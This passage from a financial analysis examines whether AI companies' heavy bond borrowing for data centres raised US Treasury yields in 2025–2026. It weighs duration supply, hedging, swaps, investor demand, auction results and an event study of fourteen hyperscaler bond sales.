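Half is a typical amount to hedge, according to Amol Dhargalkar of the advisory firm Chatham Financial in *Analysis-Corporate hedging to save debt costs may have worsened 10yr sell-off* (Ramakrishnan and Barbuscia, 2025). Companies planned to sell nearly $190 billion of bonds in January 2025, and bankers thought the companies' hedges had worsened a fall in Treasury prices. The ten-year yield rose from 4.38% on 17 December to 4.8% on 13 January, while dealers' bets against ten-year Treasury futures reached a record. But the Treasury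 was also auctioning more than $100 billion of debt, and investors were worried about inflation and the incoming president's policies. Companies usually disclose these hedges only later, so nobody could tell how much of the rise the hedges had caused.

The company's own hedge shouldn't have a lasting effect, because the company buys the Treasuries back once it has sold its bonds, which reverses the pressure on yields. Banks that handle the sale hedge in a similar way. While they hold company bonds they haven't yet sold to investors, they can sell Treasuries of the same maturity to protect themselves against a general rise in yields. According to BNY, banks and broker-dealers also do this to earn the credit spread without taking interest-rate risk.

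When a long-term investor hedges, the effect can last for years. A hedge fund might find Meta's credit spread attractive but not want to bet on interest rates, so it buys the Meta bond, sells a Treasury short and keeps both positions. Other investors must then hold more Treasuries for as long as the trade is open. The trade also tends to narrow Meta's credit spread, because buying the Meta bond pushes its yield down and shorting the Treasury pushes the Treasury yield up.

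TwentyFour Asset Management describes such hedging as a "second round of selling pressure", on top of the money that pension funds and insurers move out of Treasuries. This is right for the market as a whole, but each dollar of bonds adds to only one of the two rounds. Suppose Alphabet sells $6 billion of 30-year bonds. Insurers buy $4 billion of them instead of Treasuries, and hedge funds buy the other $2 billion and short $2 billion of Treasuries. The rest of the market then has to hold $6 billion more in long Treasuries, the same amount as Alphabet sold. Hedging by buyers is one way the supply of duration reaches the Treasury market. Only the temporary hedges of companies and their banks add to that supply, and they should raise Treasury yields before a deal, with the effect fading afterwards.

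### Floating-rate loans and swaps

Some data-centre debt never enters the bond market. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found that bonds were still the hyperscalers' main source of borrowing. But private lenders also make large loans, often to a separate company that builds a data centre and leases it to the hyperscaler. These lenders usually want a *floating* rate, which follows short-term rates, so the loans have almost no duration.

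But the borrower usually wants to know what it will pay. It can fix the cost with an *interest-rate swap*, a contract in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a floating one. If a developer borrows $1 billion for ten years at the overnight rate plus 2.5 percentage points, it can agree with a bank to pay 4.5% a year and receive the overnight rate. The bank's payments cancel the floating part of the developer's interest, so it pays 7% a year even if the overnight rate changes.

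The bank is now receiving a fixed 4.5% for ten years and paying the overnight rate. Apart from default risk, this is the same as owning a ten-year bond bought with short-term borrowing, so the bank loses money if rates rise. To remove this interest-rate risk, it can short Treasuries or find an investor who wants to receive the fixed rate. Either way, someone has to take on another $1 billion of ten-year interest-rate risk, even though nobody has issued a new bond.

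De Vere and colleagues call this *synthetic* duration supply. Market participants told them that it may have added $50 billion or more in ten-year equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. In June, Ramaswamy said the figure was probably higher by then. For comparison, the Treasury had sold $540 billion of ten-year notes over the previous year, according to BNN Bloomberg. The $50 billion estimate comes from conversations, and there is no public count to check it against. The same article gives one reason to expect more of these swaps. Many institutions limit how much of one company's debt and how much duration they will hold, which pushes large borrowers towards shorter or floating-rate debt that they then have to swap.

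This route should move the gap between Treasury yields and swap rates in the opposite direction from government borrowing. When many borrowers want to pay a fixed rate, the fixed rate on new swaps rises. Treasury yields also rise, but by less, so Treasuries become expensive compared with swaps. When the government sells more debt, Treasury yields rise more than swap rates, and Treasuries become cheap compared with swaps. De Vere and colleagues use this difference to look for signs of AI borrowing in market prices.

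### When technology bonds replace bank bonds

Hyperscalers could add duration to the market by replacing banks as bond issuers, even if the total amount of company bonds stayed the same. Financial companies sold about 38% of investment-grade bonds in 2025, and they usually swap the fixed rate for a floating one. Banks often earn floating rates on their loans, so they prefer to pay floating rates on their debt.

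The steps are easiest to follow with one deal, based on the account in De Vere and colleagues:

1. A bank sells $10 billion of ten-year bonds to an insurer. The insurer now holds the interest-rate risk.
2. The bank uses a swap to turn its fixed payments into floating ones. A swap dealer pays it the fixed rate.
3. The dealer needs fixed payments coming in to cover those going out. It gets them from a hedge fund that owns $10 billion of Treasuries and has agreed to pay a fixed rate on a swap of its own.
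4. The hedge fund still owns the Treasuries, but it has passed on their interest-rate risk.

The insurer has in effect taken $10 billion of interest-rate risk out of the Treasury market. If the insurer instead buys $10 billion of Amazon bonds and the bank sells none, Amazon keeps its fixed rate and doesn't need a swap. The dealer no longer wants the hedge fund's fixed payments, so the fund must either bear the risk on its Treasuries or sell them. The insurer holds the same amount of company debt and issuance hasn't changed, but other investors have to take on $10 billion more of ten-year risk.

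The term premium would rise as a result. Swap rates would also rise relative to Treasury yields, because fewer borrowers would want to receive a fixed rate. De Vere and colleagues say only that it is "conceivable" that banks will sell fewer bonds.

The effect on Treasury yields also depends on which borrowers the hyperscalers displace. Utilities, like hyperscalers, tend to keep their fixed rates. If a utility puts off a $10 billion bond because Amazon has just sold one of the same maturity, the total interest-rate risk stays the same. Something like this may be happening with the longest bonds. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* found that hyperscalers have sold a third of investment-grade bonds with maturities of 30 years or longer, but account for only about 4% of the debt outstanding. Other issuers have been avoiding long bonds because long-term yields are high compared with short-term ones. This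 offsets some of the duration that hyperscalers add, so analysts who count only the new technology bonds will overestimate the effect on Treasuries.

### The effect of the building itself

A data centre uses labour, equipment and power today in return for income later. If companies want to build much more, and households and other firms don't want to save more, the standard account is that real yields rise until some people save more or some other projects no longer look worthwhile.

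A company can reduce demand for Treasuries even without borrowing, if it pays for construction out of its own profits. Alphabet bought back no stock in the third quarter of 2026 because it was spending so much on construction. In earlier years, its shareholders would have received that cash and put some of it into bonds.

Jonathan Hill, who runs US inflation strategy at Barclays, thought he saw this route in the market in the spring. He said in BNN Bloomberg's article that expected inflation rises sharply in a normal inflation scare. This time real yields had gone up while expected inflation stayed fairly contained. Hill thought this was consistent with an investment boom that needs capital now and may make the economy more productive later. He also said that government borrowing was driving yields up, and a larger deficit would raise real yields in much the same way.

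Real yields are also an imperfect sign of investment demand, because inflation-protected Treasuries have duration too. Their owners will want a higher premium if there is too much interest-rate risk to hold. A larger supply of duration could therefore produce the pattern Hill described. A better sign of the investment route would be a rise in the inflation-adjusted short-term rate that investors expect many years from now, but economists can only estimate that with models.

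Building data centres can also raise inflation. ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS argues that the interesting competition is for labour, energy and productive capacity rather than dollars. If data centre developers outbid other builders for electricians and power, costs rise elsewhere in the economy, and the Federal Reserve may raise its policy rate or keep it high for longer. Thomas Urano of the investment firm Sage Advisory compared the companies' spending, which he put at $750 billion to $850 billion a year, to a federal stimulus package.

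The effect on yields depends on how long investors expect the higher rates to last. Suppose they come to expect that the Fed's rate will be half a percentage point higher for the next three years and then return to its old path. The average over two years rises by 50 basis points, but the average over ten years rises by only

(3 × 50) / 10 = 15 basis points

and the average over 30 years by 5. This route should therefore have its largest effect on the two-year yield. It should also raise *breakeven* inflation, the gap between ordinary and real yields, unless investors trust the Fed to bring inflation down quickly.

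In Vayanos and Vila's model, long-term yields respond even less than these averages suggest, because arbitrageurs won't take enough risk to pass on the whole change. A one-percentage-point change in the expected short-term rate over ten years moves the ten-year yield by only 35 to 50 basis points, and a similar change over 30 years hardly affects the 30-year yield. This may help explain why the ten-year yield rose more than the 30-year yield in 2026.

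But the Fed had many other reasons to keep rates high. The ten-year yield rose 51 basis points between 27 February, just before the conflict with Iran began, and 27 May. PIMCO attributed 38 basis points of the rise to higher expected rates and 13 to the term premium. The timing makes an energy shock the more obvious cause of higher expected rates, although AI spending may have contributed. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) lists strong AI investment among the reasons global growth held up before the conflict.

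### Telling the routes apart

The table lists the price that each route should move most clearly, along with other events that could move the same price.

| Route | Price to watch | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Duration supply | Term premium, most of all in long-term yields | Government deficits; more volatile short-term rates |
| Hedging by companies and their banks | Treasury yields just before a bond sale, with a fall afterwards | Economic news in the same days; Treasury auctions |
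| Swaps on floating-rate loans | Swap rates compared with Treasury yields | Changes in bank regulation |
| Technology bonds replacing bank bonds | Term premium, and swap rates compared with Treasury yields | Banks borrowing less for their own reasons |
| Investment demand | Real yields | Government deficits; duration supply |
| Inflation and the Fed | Two-year yield and breakeven inflation | Energy prices |

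Researchers can't identify AI borrowing from any one of these prices. They can learn more from several of them on days when companies announce bond sales, since deficits and energy prices don't usually change on the same day. AMRO did this in the study that Newsroom America reported. It treated a higher term premium as a sign of duration supply, higher real yields as a sign of investment demand, and breakeven inflation and expected short-term rates as signs of the inflation route.

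Such tests are better suited to detecting the effect of duration supply than the effect of construction. A bond announcement gives investors clear news about the supply of duration but less about construction, because a company like Alphabet has usually published its spending plans already. If investment demand pushed yields up gradually over the year, tests based on announcement days could miss most of the increase.

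### Does it matter that banks can create money?

ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS rejects the idea of a fixed pool of savings because banks create deposits when they lend. *Money Creation in the Modern Economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) explains that commercial banks create most money by lending. When a bank lends Oracle $1 billion, it adds $1 billion to Oracle's account, so nobody has to sell a Treasury to fund the loan. When Oracle pays a builder, the deposit moves to the builder's account.

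As a matter of accounting, money spent on corporate bonds isn't lost to the Treasury. If an insurer buys $1 billion of Meta bonds, its deposit passes to Meta and then to Meta's suppliers, who can buy Treasuries with it. ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS similarly argues that government borrowing doesn't drain a fixed pool of savings, because a $100 billion deficit leaves the private sector with $100 billion more in financial assets.

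But the sale leaves investors as a group with $1 billion more in long-term bonds, even though the amount of money is unchanged. The insurer has exchanged a deposit, which carries no interest-rate risk, for a 30-year bond. The supplier now has the deposit, but it needs that money to pay its workers and is unlikely to put it into a 30-year Treasury. If the insurer would otherwise have bought a Treasury, someone else now has to be persuaded to own it.

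In Vayanos and Vila's relation, the premium depends on how much interest-rate risk arbitrageurs hold, how volatile rates are and how much arbitrageurs dislike the risk. It doesn't depend on the amount of saving. Banks can create any number of deposits without making anyone more willing to own a 40-year bond. ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS can therefore reject the idea of a fixed pool of saving and still accept that AI debt affects yields.

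The objection doesn't rule out the investment and inflation routes either, because banks can't create electricians or power stations. If the economy has idle workers and equipment, new loans can raise output without much effect on interest rates. If it doesn't, the extra spending pushes up prices. McLeay and colleagues also stress that the central bank ultimately controls the amount of money, normally by setting interest rates. A lending boom that worries the Fed can therefore lead to higher rates, even if banks still have money to lend.

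Amazon's $80 billion credit line shows why the form of the borrowing matters more than the amount of money. If Amazon draws on it at a floating rate, its banks create new deposits and investors take on almost no additional interest-rate risk. If Amazon then swaps the loan into a fixed rate for ten years, the amount of money doesn't change, but someone has to take on $80 billion of ten-year interest-rate risk.

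## Who buys the bonds, and do they buy fewer Treasuries as a result?

How much a hyperscaler's bond raises Treasury yields depends on whether its buyers give up a Treasury or another company's bond to own it.

In Quartz's *The AI boom isn't just a stock market story*, Neil Sun of RBC Global Asset Management estimates that US pension funds and insurers buy about 30% of investment-grade company bonds and that foreign investors buy a similar share. Jason Greenblath of American Century Investments says the demand comes mostly from "Asia and insurance".

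A life insurer that sells an annuity takes a customer's savings and promises an income for life. If the long-term bonds it buys to fund that income yield more, it can offer a larger income or keep more profit. Pension funds make similar promises. US companies must also value the pensions they owe using yields on high-quality company bonds, so when a pension fund owns such bonds, its assets and obligations rise and fall together. Treasuries match those obligations less closely because their prices don't follow changes in credit spreads.

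Private investors abroad compare the return on American bonds, minus the cost of protection against a fall in the dollar, with what they can earn at home. Hedge funds look for small price gaps. They short Treasuries to hedge company bonds, but they also buy Treasuries, often with borrowed money. Axios reports that foreign central banks and finance ministries have become less willing to buy Treasuries, which leaves more of the market to hedge funds.

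Index funds have little choice but to buy the bonds that enter their index. In January, Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated how the index would change if hyperscalers used investment-grade bonds to pay for a fifth of their planned capital spending over four years. According to Quartz, he projected that Alphabet would rise from the 67th-largest issuer to the eighth, and that Amazon would reach the top three. Not all of the index funds' purchases would come at the expense of Treasuries, because a fund that holds only company bonds makes room by selling other company bonds.

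### Why an insurer might choose Alphabet

Suppose an insurer has promised to pay $100 million in 30 years. Treasuries yield 5.4%, Alphabet's bonds yield 6.4%, and the insurer can reinvest the interest at the same rates. The amount it needs to invest today is

Treasuries: $100 million / 1.054³⁰ ≈ $20.6 million

Alphabet: $100 million / 1.064³⁰ ≈ $15.6 million

Alphabet's bond meets the same promise for about a quarter less money, and its duration is only slightly shorter.

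In return, the insurer takes the risk that Alphabet defaults. If bondholders would recover 40% of their money in a default, the extra yield covers the expected losses as long as the chance of default is below about 1.6% a year, or nearly 40% over 30 years. An insurer that thinks Alphabet is much safer than that will prefer Alphabet's bond, unless it expects to need cash in a crisis, when Treasuries are easier to sell.

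Capital rules reduce the advantage a little. Regulators require insurers to hold more of their shareholders' money against losses on a company bond than on a Treasury. If the Alphabet bond needs an extra $1 of capital for every $100 invested, and shareholders want 10% a year on that dollar, the rule costs the insurer 10 cents a year. The bond still earns $1 a year more than the Treasury.

A cap on each borrower is a stricter limit. An insurer with $50 billion of investments and a cap of 1% per company can own at most $500 million of Alphabet's debt, however attractive the yield, and $2.5 billion from the five hyperscalers together. Such caps rarely matter when hundreds of companies are borrowing, but matter much more when five companies sell over $200 billion of bonds in a year. Banks have caps too. MSCI says that they buy credit default swaps to stay within these limits, and that the swaps,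 which pay out if a borrower defaults, have become more expensive.

The timing of bond sales makes the caps harder to manage. Credit strategists complained that AI borrowing was spread over many years and poorly signalled in advance (Baird-Remba, 2026, *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite*). An insurer close to its cap on Meta has to buy today's bond or save room for a later one that may pay more, without knowing when Meta will next issue bonds.

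Insurers may therefore switch out of Treasuries readily at first and then stop, even if company bonds keep getting cheaper. Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments told Axios that corporate bonds were competing directly with long-term Treasuries, but she ruled out a "full rotation" because the corporate market is not deep enough. Institutions also limit how much lower-rated debt they buy, though this does not restrict purchases of Microsoft's bonds, because Microsoft has a higher credit rating than the US government.

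### What foreign investors bought

Yardeni Research supports its crowding-out argument with figures on foreign purchases. In the 12 months to June 2026, private foreign investors bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds. (Treasury notes mature in two to ten years, and bonds in 20 or 30.) These investors had bought far more Treasuries a year earlier, as the table shows. The table's figures come from the US Treasury's *Treasury International Capital Data for June* (2026).

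| Net purchases by private foreign investors | 12 months to June 2025 | 12 months to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury notes and bonds | $561bn | $329bn | −$232bn |
| Corporate bonds | $317bn | $390bn | +$74bn |
| Shares | $637bn | $805bn | +$168bn |
| Bonds of government agencies | $114bn | $147bn | +$33bn |

Even if every extra dollar spent on corporate bonds came out of Treasuries, that would explain less than a third of the fall. Hyperscaler borrowing would explain even less, since BNY estimates that hyperscalers issued just over 12% of the investment-grade bonds sold in 2026.

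Shares attracted more than twice as much of the extra money. Foreign investors bought a record $425.6 billion of US stocks and investment funds in the second quarter (Peck, 2026, *Foreign investors are loving the U.S. stock market*). Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations attributes much of the year's inflow to South Korea, according to 证券时报's *爆买超6万亿，美债美股，惊现罕见一幕* (2026). As shares in Samsung and SK Hynix rose sharply, Korean investors reached their limits on concentrated holdings and moved money abroad, mostly into US stocks. Both companies make memory chips for AI, so the AI boom may have drawn some money away from Treasuries through the stock market, independently of hyperscalers' bond sales.

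The monthly figures also don't fit a simple switch from Treasuries to corporate bonds, because private foreign investors' purchases of the two rose and fell together. In March 2026 these investors bought $51.5 billion of Treasury notes and bonds and $67.3 billion of corporate bonds. Purchases of both were weaker in April, strong in May, and only $16.6 billion and $23.9 billion in June. If investors had been switching, they should have bought few Treasuries in the months when they bought many corporate bonds. Four months is a short period, but this looks more like changes in the total amount of money going into US bonds.

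Lotfi Karoui of the asset manager PIMCO says in *The Credit Market Lens* that the weaker demand most likely has another cause: government bonds in other countries now pay enough to keep investors at home. For example, a Japanese insurer that buys a US bond and protects itself against a fall in the dollar pays roughly the gap between US and Japanese short-term rates for that protection. If the gap is three percentage points, a Treasury yielding 5% earns the insurer 2% in yen, and an Alphabet bond yielding 6% earns 3%. If a Japanese government bond pays 2.5%, the insurer will stop buying Treasuries but may keep buying Alphabet's bonds.

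The purchase data would then show the pattern that Yardeni describes, although rising Japanese yields were the original cause. By late July, ten-year Japanese government bonds did yield more than Treasuries after hedging costs. Japanese investors had been net sellers of long-term US debt in the first five months of the year, and Karoui infers that they sold mostly government bonds. He sees little evidence that AI bonds are crowding out Treasuries.

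The Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever likewise points to higher yields at home, and adds worries about US deficits and the Federal Reserve's commitment to its inflation target. His column, published by BIX Malaysia as *Plunging private foreign demand can fan US bond rout flames*, also describes sales by foreign governments. These would be hard to attribute to AI bonds, since some central banks were turning to gold and Japan was supporting its currency. Foreign holdings of Treasuries at the New York Fed had fallen to $2.6 trillion, the lowest in 14 years.

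### Purchases and holdings can move in opposite directions

Foreign investors' Treasury holdings fell by $75.5 billion in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Foreign Treasury Holdings Fall $75.5 Billion Despite September Net Purchases* (2026). But they bought a net $80.7 billion of notes and bonds that month and added $3.5 billion of short-term Treasury bills. Holdings are measured at market value, which falls when yields rise. A loss of about $160 billion, or 1.7%, on existing holdings would explain the difference.

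Private investors accounted for $53.1 billion of the September purchases of notes and bonds, more than three times what they had bought in June. Yields were much higher by September, which may have led some of them to return.

Country figures are less reliable because they mostly record where an investor keeps a security. In the year to June 2026, recorded holdings fell by $98 billion for mainland China and rose by $84 billion for the United Kingdom, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities*. But if a Chinese investor keeps its Treasuries with a London bank, they can count as British. The purchase data also group Amazon's bonds with every other company's, so they can't show who buys AI companies' bonds in particular.

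### BNY's custody records

BNY looks after securities for other institutions, so it can compare what different groups of clients own. It found that holdings of long-term Treasuries fell from mid-June 2026 through the summer, before domestic investors partly reversed the decline. Over the year, banks and broker-dealers cut their Treasury holdings by 12% and increased their holdings of investment-grade credit by 9%. BNY reads this as a modest shift from Treasuries to company bonds.

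The percentages don't show how much money moved from Treasuries to company bonds. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of Treasuries and $20 billion of company bonds. If it cuts its Treasuries by 12% and increases its company bonds by 9%, it sells $12 billion of Treasuries but buys only $1.8 billion of company bonds. Banks may also have sold some of the Treasuries to hedge company bonds they own.

It is also unsurprising that most groups own more company bonds, since companies have sold a record amount of new debt and somebody must own it. Total holdings rise even if investors want the bonds no more than before. Similarly, if foreigners buy fewer Treasuries while the government keeps borrowing, domestic investors end up with more. Changes in holdings can show who bought the new debt, but judging how willingly they bought it requires looking at prices.

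Pension funds, endowments and other asset owners, which BNY counts as one group, also cut their Treasuries, but they were the only group that did not increase its holdings of company bonds. This is some evidence against the idea, described by Baird-Remba in November, that pension funds are swapping Treasuries for technology debt. They may have replaced other companies' bonds with hyperscaler bonds, but BNY's figures cover credit as a whole and can't show this. Insurers' regulatory filings would be a better test because they list individual bonds, so researchers could compare an insurer's holdings before and after it bought bonds from Alphabet.

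Investment managers, by contrast, increased their Treasury holdings by more than 50%, though from a smaller base. BNY concluded that there was "no broad cause for alarm yet".

### Treasury auctions and company order books

The Treasury sells 30-year bonds by auction. Bidders state the yield they want, and the Treasury accepts the lowest yields first until it has sold everything. All the winners receive the highest yield it accepted. The *bid-to-cover ratio* is the value of all bids divided by the amount sold.

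The table below compares four auctions. The November figures come from the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2025), and the others from its 2026 releases for February, May and June.

| Auction of 30-year bonds | Amount sold | Highest accepted yield | Bid-to-cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | $25bn | 4.694% | 2.29 |
| 12 February 2026 | $25bn | 4.750% | 2.66 |
| 13 May 2026 | $25bn | 5.046% | 2.30 |
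| 11 June 2026 | $22bn | 5.020% | 2.33 |

Demand was clearly weaker in May and June than in February. Bids also became more spread out. To sell the last of its bonds, the Treasury had to accept a yield 3.2 basis points above the median winning bid in February and 6 basis points above it in June, even though it was selling fewer bonds in June.

But the February auction may have been unusually good. The May and June ratios were slightly higher than the November 2025 ratio. November isn't a clean comparison either, because Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon sold about $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025, according to Quartz.

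A low ratio doesn't always mean that investors stayed away. At the November 2025 auction the ratio was below the average of 2.40 for the previous 12 auctions, according to *Bond Market Update* (2025), but investors other than the main dealers still took 85.5% of the bonds, close to their usual 87%. A steady ratio also doesn't prove that demand is steady, because bidders choose their yields based on current market yields. An auction at 5.05% can attract as many bids as one at 4.69%, even if few of those bidders would still buy at 4.69%.

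Traders therefore also look at the *tail*, the amount by which a new bond's yield at auction exceeds its yield in trading before the auction. In November 2025 it was one basis point. BNY found that the 30-year auctions early in 2026 had yields below those in pre-auction trading, but that the auctions from April onwards had tails. A tail is good evidence that bidders wanted less than traders had expected, but traders can't tell from it whether bidders were worried about inflation or keeping money to buy Amazon's bonds.

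BNY compared these Treasury auction results with orders for hyperscaler bonds maturing in 20 years or more. If investors were turning from Treasuries to technology debt, orders for the company bonds should have stayed strong while Treasury auctions weakened. The results roughly fit that pattern. Average bid-to-cover ratios for 20-year and 30-year Treasuries drifted down during 2026, although they remained within their historical range, and orders for hyperscaler bonds rose slightly relative to the amounts for sale.

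Order books are a weak measure of demand, though, because fund managers often ask for more bonds than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. BNY adds that the trend depends on when each company borrowed. Orders for one part of Amazon's summer deal were only 1.4 times the amount for sale, when SpaceX's spread had jumped by nearly a percentage point. If Amazon had borrowed after Alphabet, the trend might have been downward.

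The *new-issue concession*, the extra yield a company offers above the yield on its existing bonds, is more informative. Nvidia paid about 5 basis points on its long bonds in mid-June, while Amazon in July and Alphabet in August each paid more than 20. So buyers kept placing orders, but companies had to offer larger concessions to attract them.

### Do wider spreads make the bonds less of a rival?

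MSCI argues that AI debt competes less directly with Treasuries as its credit spreads rise. When a hyperscaler's bond yields barely more than a Treasury, a cautious investor can treat the two as almost the same asset. Once its spread approaches that of an ordinary corporate bond, it looks more like a bet on the company, and the investor may go back to Treasuries.

Investors who choose by total yield, whom PIMCO calls "all-in yield buyers", react in the opposite way. Suppose an insurer needs 6.4% to make its annuities profitable and Treasuries pay 5.4%. It will ignore an Alphabet bond with a spread of 80 basis points but buy one with a spread of 100. A wider spread therefore makes this insurer more likely to buy Alphabet's bonds instead of Treasuries.

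The better view depends on why the spread widened. If Alphabet has become more likely to default, the extra yield only compensates investors for the extra risk, and MSCI's argument holds. If Alphabet is as safe as before but has sold more bonds than its usual buyers wanted, the bonds are a bargain for any investor who can hold more of them.

Comparing bonds that the same company has sold in different currencies can help separate the two, since the company's ability to repay them is nearly identical. An analysis in Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that hyperscalers' dollar bonds had been more volatile than their euro bonds, and attributed the difference to heavier supply and investor fatigue in the dollar market. At least some of the widening therefore seems to come from supply, which supports the total-yield view.

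But spreads did widen, which shows that investors don't treat the two kinds of bond as interchangeable. Suppose heavy borrowing pushes the yield on Alphabet's 30-year bond up by 40 basis points. If investors saw no difference between that bond and a Treasury, they would sell Treasuries to buy it until the Treasury yield had also risen by 40 basis points, leaving the spread unchanged. If they never switched between the two, the Treasury yield would not change and the spread would widen by the full 40. TwentyFour Asset Management reported a widening of about 30 basis points for 2026, which suggests that the borrowing raised yields on company bonds more than yields on Treasuries.

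MSCI acknowledges that a large enough supply of AI debt could raise yields on all debt, including Treasuries. Its evidence on spreads also comes from five-year bonds, but competition should be strongest among bonds of 20 years or more.

BNY found that 30-year Treasury yields and the spreads on 30-year hyperscaler bonds rose together from late June. That fits with investors wanting higher yields on any long bond, and a further increase on one from a company that will soon borrow again. If they had simply come to prefer hyperscaler bonds to Treasuries, Treasury yields would also have risen, but spreads should have narrowed.

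## What happens to Treasury yields when a hyperscaler sells bonds?

Many things move Treasury yields over a whole summer, and analysts looking at the same months disagreed about the cause. In June, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that analysts saw AI borrowing as one reason for May's fall in bond prices, which had pushed the 30-year yield to its highest level since 2007. PIMCO thought this explanation was overstated and attributed most of the rise in yields to expectations for the Federal Reserve.

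Economists can narrow down the cause with an *event study*, which here compares the days when hyperscalers announce bond sales with other days.

### AMRO's study of 14 bond sales

AMRO economists Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia published an event study of hyperscaler bonds in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, they used daily market data from January 2023 to October 2026 to examine the days around bond deals by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

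The final sample of 14 deals excludes two in which Microsoft exchanged old bonds for new ones, because an exchange adds little to the total debt that investors hold. It also excludes two announcements that fell on the same day as major economic data, because a surprising jobs or inflation report can easily move yields more than a bond sale does.

For each measure, the estimate is the difference between two averages:

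effect = average change on announcement days − average change on other days

The table shows the results for the ten-year Treasury. The figures for breakeven inflation and expected short-term rates come from subtracting the other rows, and Lu and Xia found that neither was statistically significant.

| Measure | Extra rise on announcement days |
|---|---|
| Ten-year yield | 3.8 basis points |
| Real yield | 3.1 basis points |
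| Breakeven inflation | about 0.7 basis points, not significant |
| Term premium | 2.5 basis points |
| Expected short-term rates | about 1.3 basis points, not significant |

The last four rows split the same 3.8 basis points in two ways, first into the real yield and breakeven inflation, then into the term premium and expected short-term rates.

Lu and Xia conclude that the results point mainly to duration supply and investment demand. They find little support for an effect through inflation and the Fed.

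The evidence is stronger for duration supply than for investment demand. A larger supply of duration could explain the rise in both the real yield and the term premium. Investment demand should also raise expected short-term rates, but these account for only about 1.3 of the 3.8 basis points, and some of that could reflect expected inflation.

As with investment demand, a study of single days can miss a gradual effect on inflation. Data centres might raise the price of electricity and labour over several years, and investors wouldn't necessarily learn about this on the day of a bond sale. Lu and Xia's result is therefore evidence against a jump in expected inflation on those days, but not against a slow rise.

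### How much can 14 days show?

Treasury yields move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with technology companies. Suppose that daily changes in the ten-year yield have a standard deviation of 6 basis points, which is roughly normal for these years. The average of 14 unrelated days would then have a standard error of

6 / √14 ≈ 1.6 basis points

A 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about 0.6 to 7.0 basis points, so the effect is probably above zero but could be anywhere from less than a quarter of AMRO's estimate to almost twice that.

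The result also depends on how volatile yields were when the companies borrowed. Of the $109 billion of bonds that IESE Insight (2026) counted for 2025, hyperscalers sold about $90 billion in the last four months of the year, and they borrowed even more in 2026. So many of the 14 deals probably came late in AMRO's sample. If the standard deviation on those dates was 8 basis points, the standard error would be 2.1, and an effect of 3.8 would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

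Clustering creates another problem because yields were rising in 2026 anyway. Between 2 January and 15 October the ten-year yield rose by 91 basis points, or a little under half a basis point per trading day. Even a randomly chosen day would therefore show a small "effect" compared with the flatter years before. For most of 2026 this upward drift is too small to explain AMRO's result. But from 4 August to the peak on 7 October, the yield rose by about 1.6 basis points a day, so deals in those weeks could appear to raise yields considerably more than they did. Comparing each deal only with other days in the same month would remove most of this problem.

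#### Companies choose when to borrow

Banks usually advise companies to sell bonds on days when investors seem willing to take risks. On such days investors often sell Treasuries and buy shares, which raises Treasury yields whether or not anyone issues a bond. This would make AMRO's estimate too high. Hyperscalers also often borrow soon after publishing their results, as several did in autumn 2026, when investors may still be reacting to the spending plans in them.

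Companies that wait for low yields before selling bonds could also push the estimate up. They may borrow just as yields reach a low, and some of the rise that follows would have happened without the sale.

Minute-by-minute yield data would help separate the effect of a bond sale from other influences. Banks usually announce a US investment-grade deal in the morning and price it that afternoon. If the ten-year yield jumped within minutes of the announcement, the move would be hard to attribute to general market sentiment. An estimate based on daily yields also includes the effects of everything else that happened before the close.

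#### Other companies borrow on the same days

In one week of November 2025, 28 companies, or more than five a day, sold $44.8 billion of investment-grade bonds, according to 9fin, a provider of debt market news and data. When Oracle borrowed on 2 November 2026, 16 other companies were also selling bonds.

The 3.8 basis points may therefore reflect bond sales by all companies on those days, not just by the hyperscalers. That would still support the general claim that company borrowing raises Treasury yields, but hyperscalers would account for less of the rise. Researchers could check by looking at days when large companies outside technology sold similar amounts of long-term debt. If Treasury yields rose just as much on those days, AI would matter to the result mainly through the size of the bond sales.

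#### Investors expect some of the deals

Prices react only to what investors didn't already know. If they were sure that Meta would sell $25 billion of bonds on Tuesday, yields would adjust before Tuesday. Lu and Xia acknowledge that their estimates may be too low for this reason. As a simple formula,

observed effect = full effect × (1 − share already expected)

The full effect would be 7.6 basis points if investors had already priced in half of each deal, and about 15 if they had priced in three-quarters. The credit strategists in Baird-Remba's October article complained that AI bond sales were poorly signalled in advance, which suggests that the share already priced in was not close to 100%.

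But an announcement can also change how much debt investors expect companies to sell later. If Meta sells more than investors had forecast, they may conclude that Alphabet and Amazon will too. The rise in yields then also reflects a lot of debt that no company has sold yet, so attributing the whole rise to Meta's bond would be a mistake.

### Why the effect probably fades

Multiplying AMRO's estimate by the number of deals gives

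14 × 3.8 ≈ 53 basis points

This is the total effect only if each deal caused the whole difference and none of it faded. The 14 deals date back to 2023, so the total covers more than 2026. Given the confidence interval above, the total could be anywhere from about 8 to 98 basis points.

Most of the rise in the ten-year yield after a company's deal probably doesn't last. In the first nine months of 2026, the Treasury raised about $800 billion from ten-, 20- and 30-year securities, five times what hyperscalers raised in dollar bonds. If every $20 billion of long-term debt permanently raised the ten-year yield by 3.8 basis points, the Treasury's sales alone would have added about 150 basis points, more than the yield's total rise. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the Treasury used some of the money to repay old debt and investors knew the auction schedule.

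Vayanos and Vila's model supports the same conclusion. Their estimates for central bank purchases, scaled down, suggest that a $20 billion bond sale would raise the ten-year yield by about 0.2 basis points. AMRO's estimate is nearly 20 times as large. Expectations alone could explain the difference only if investors responded to a single deal by adding something like $400 billion to their forecasts of future borrowing.

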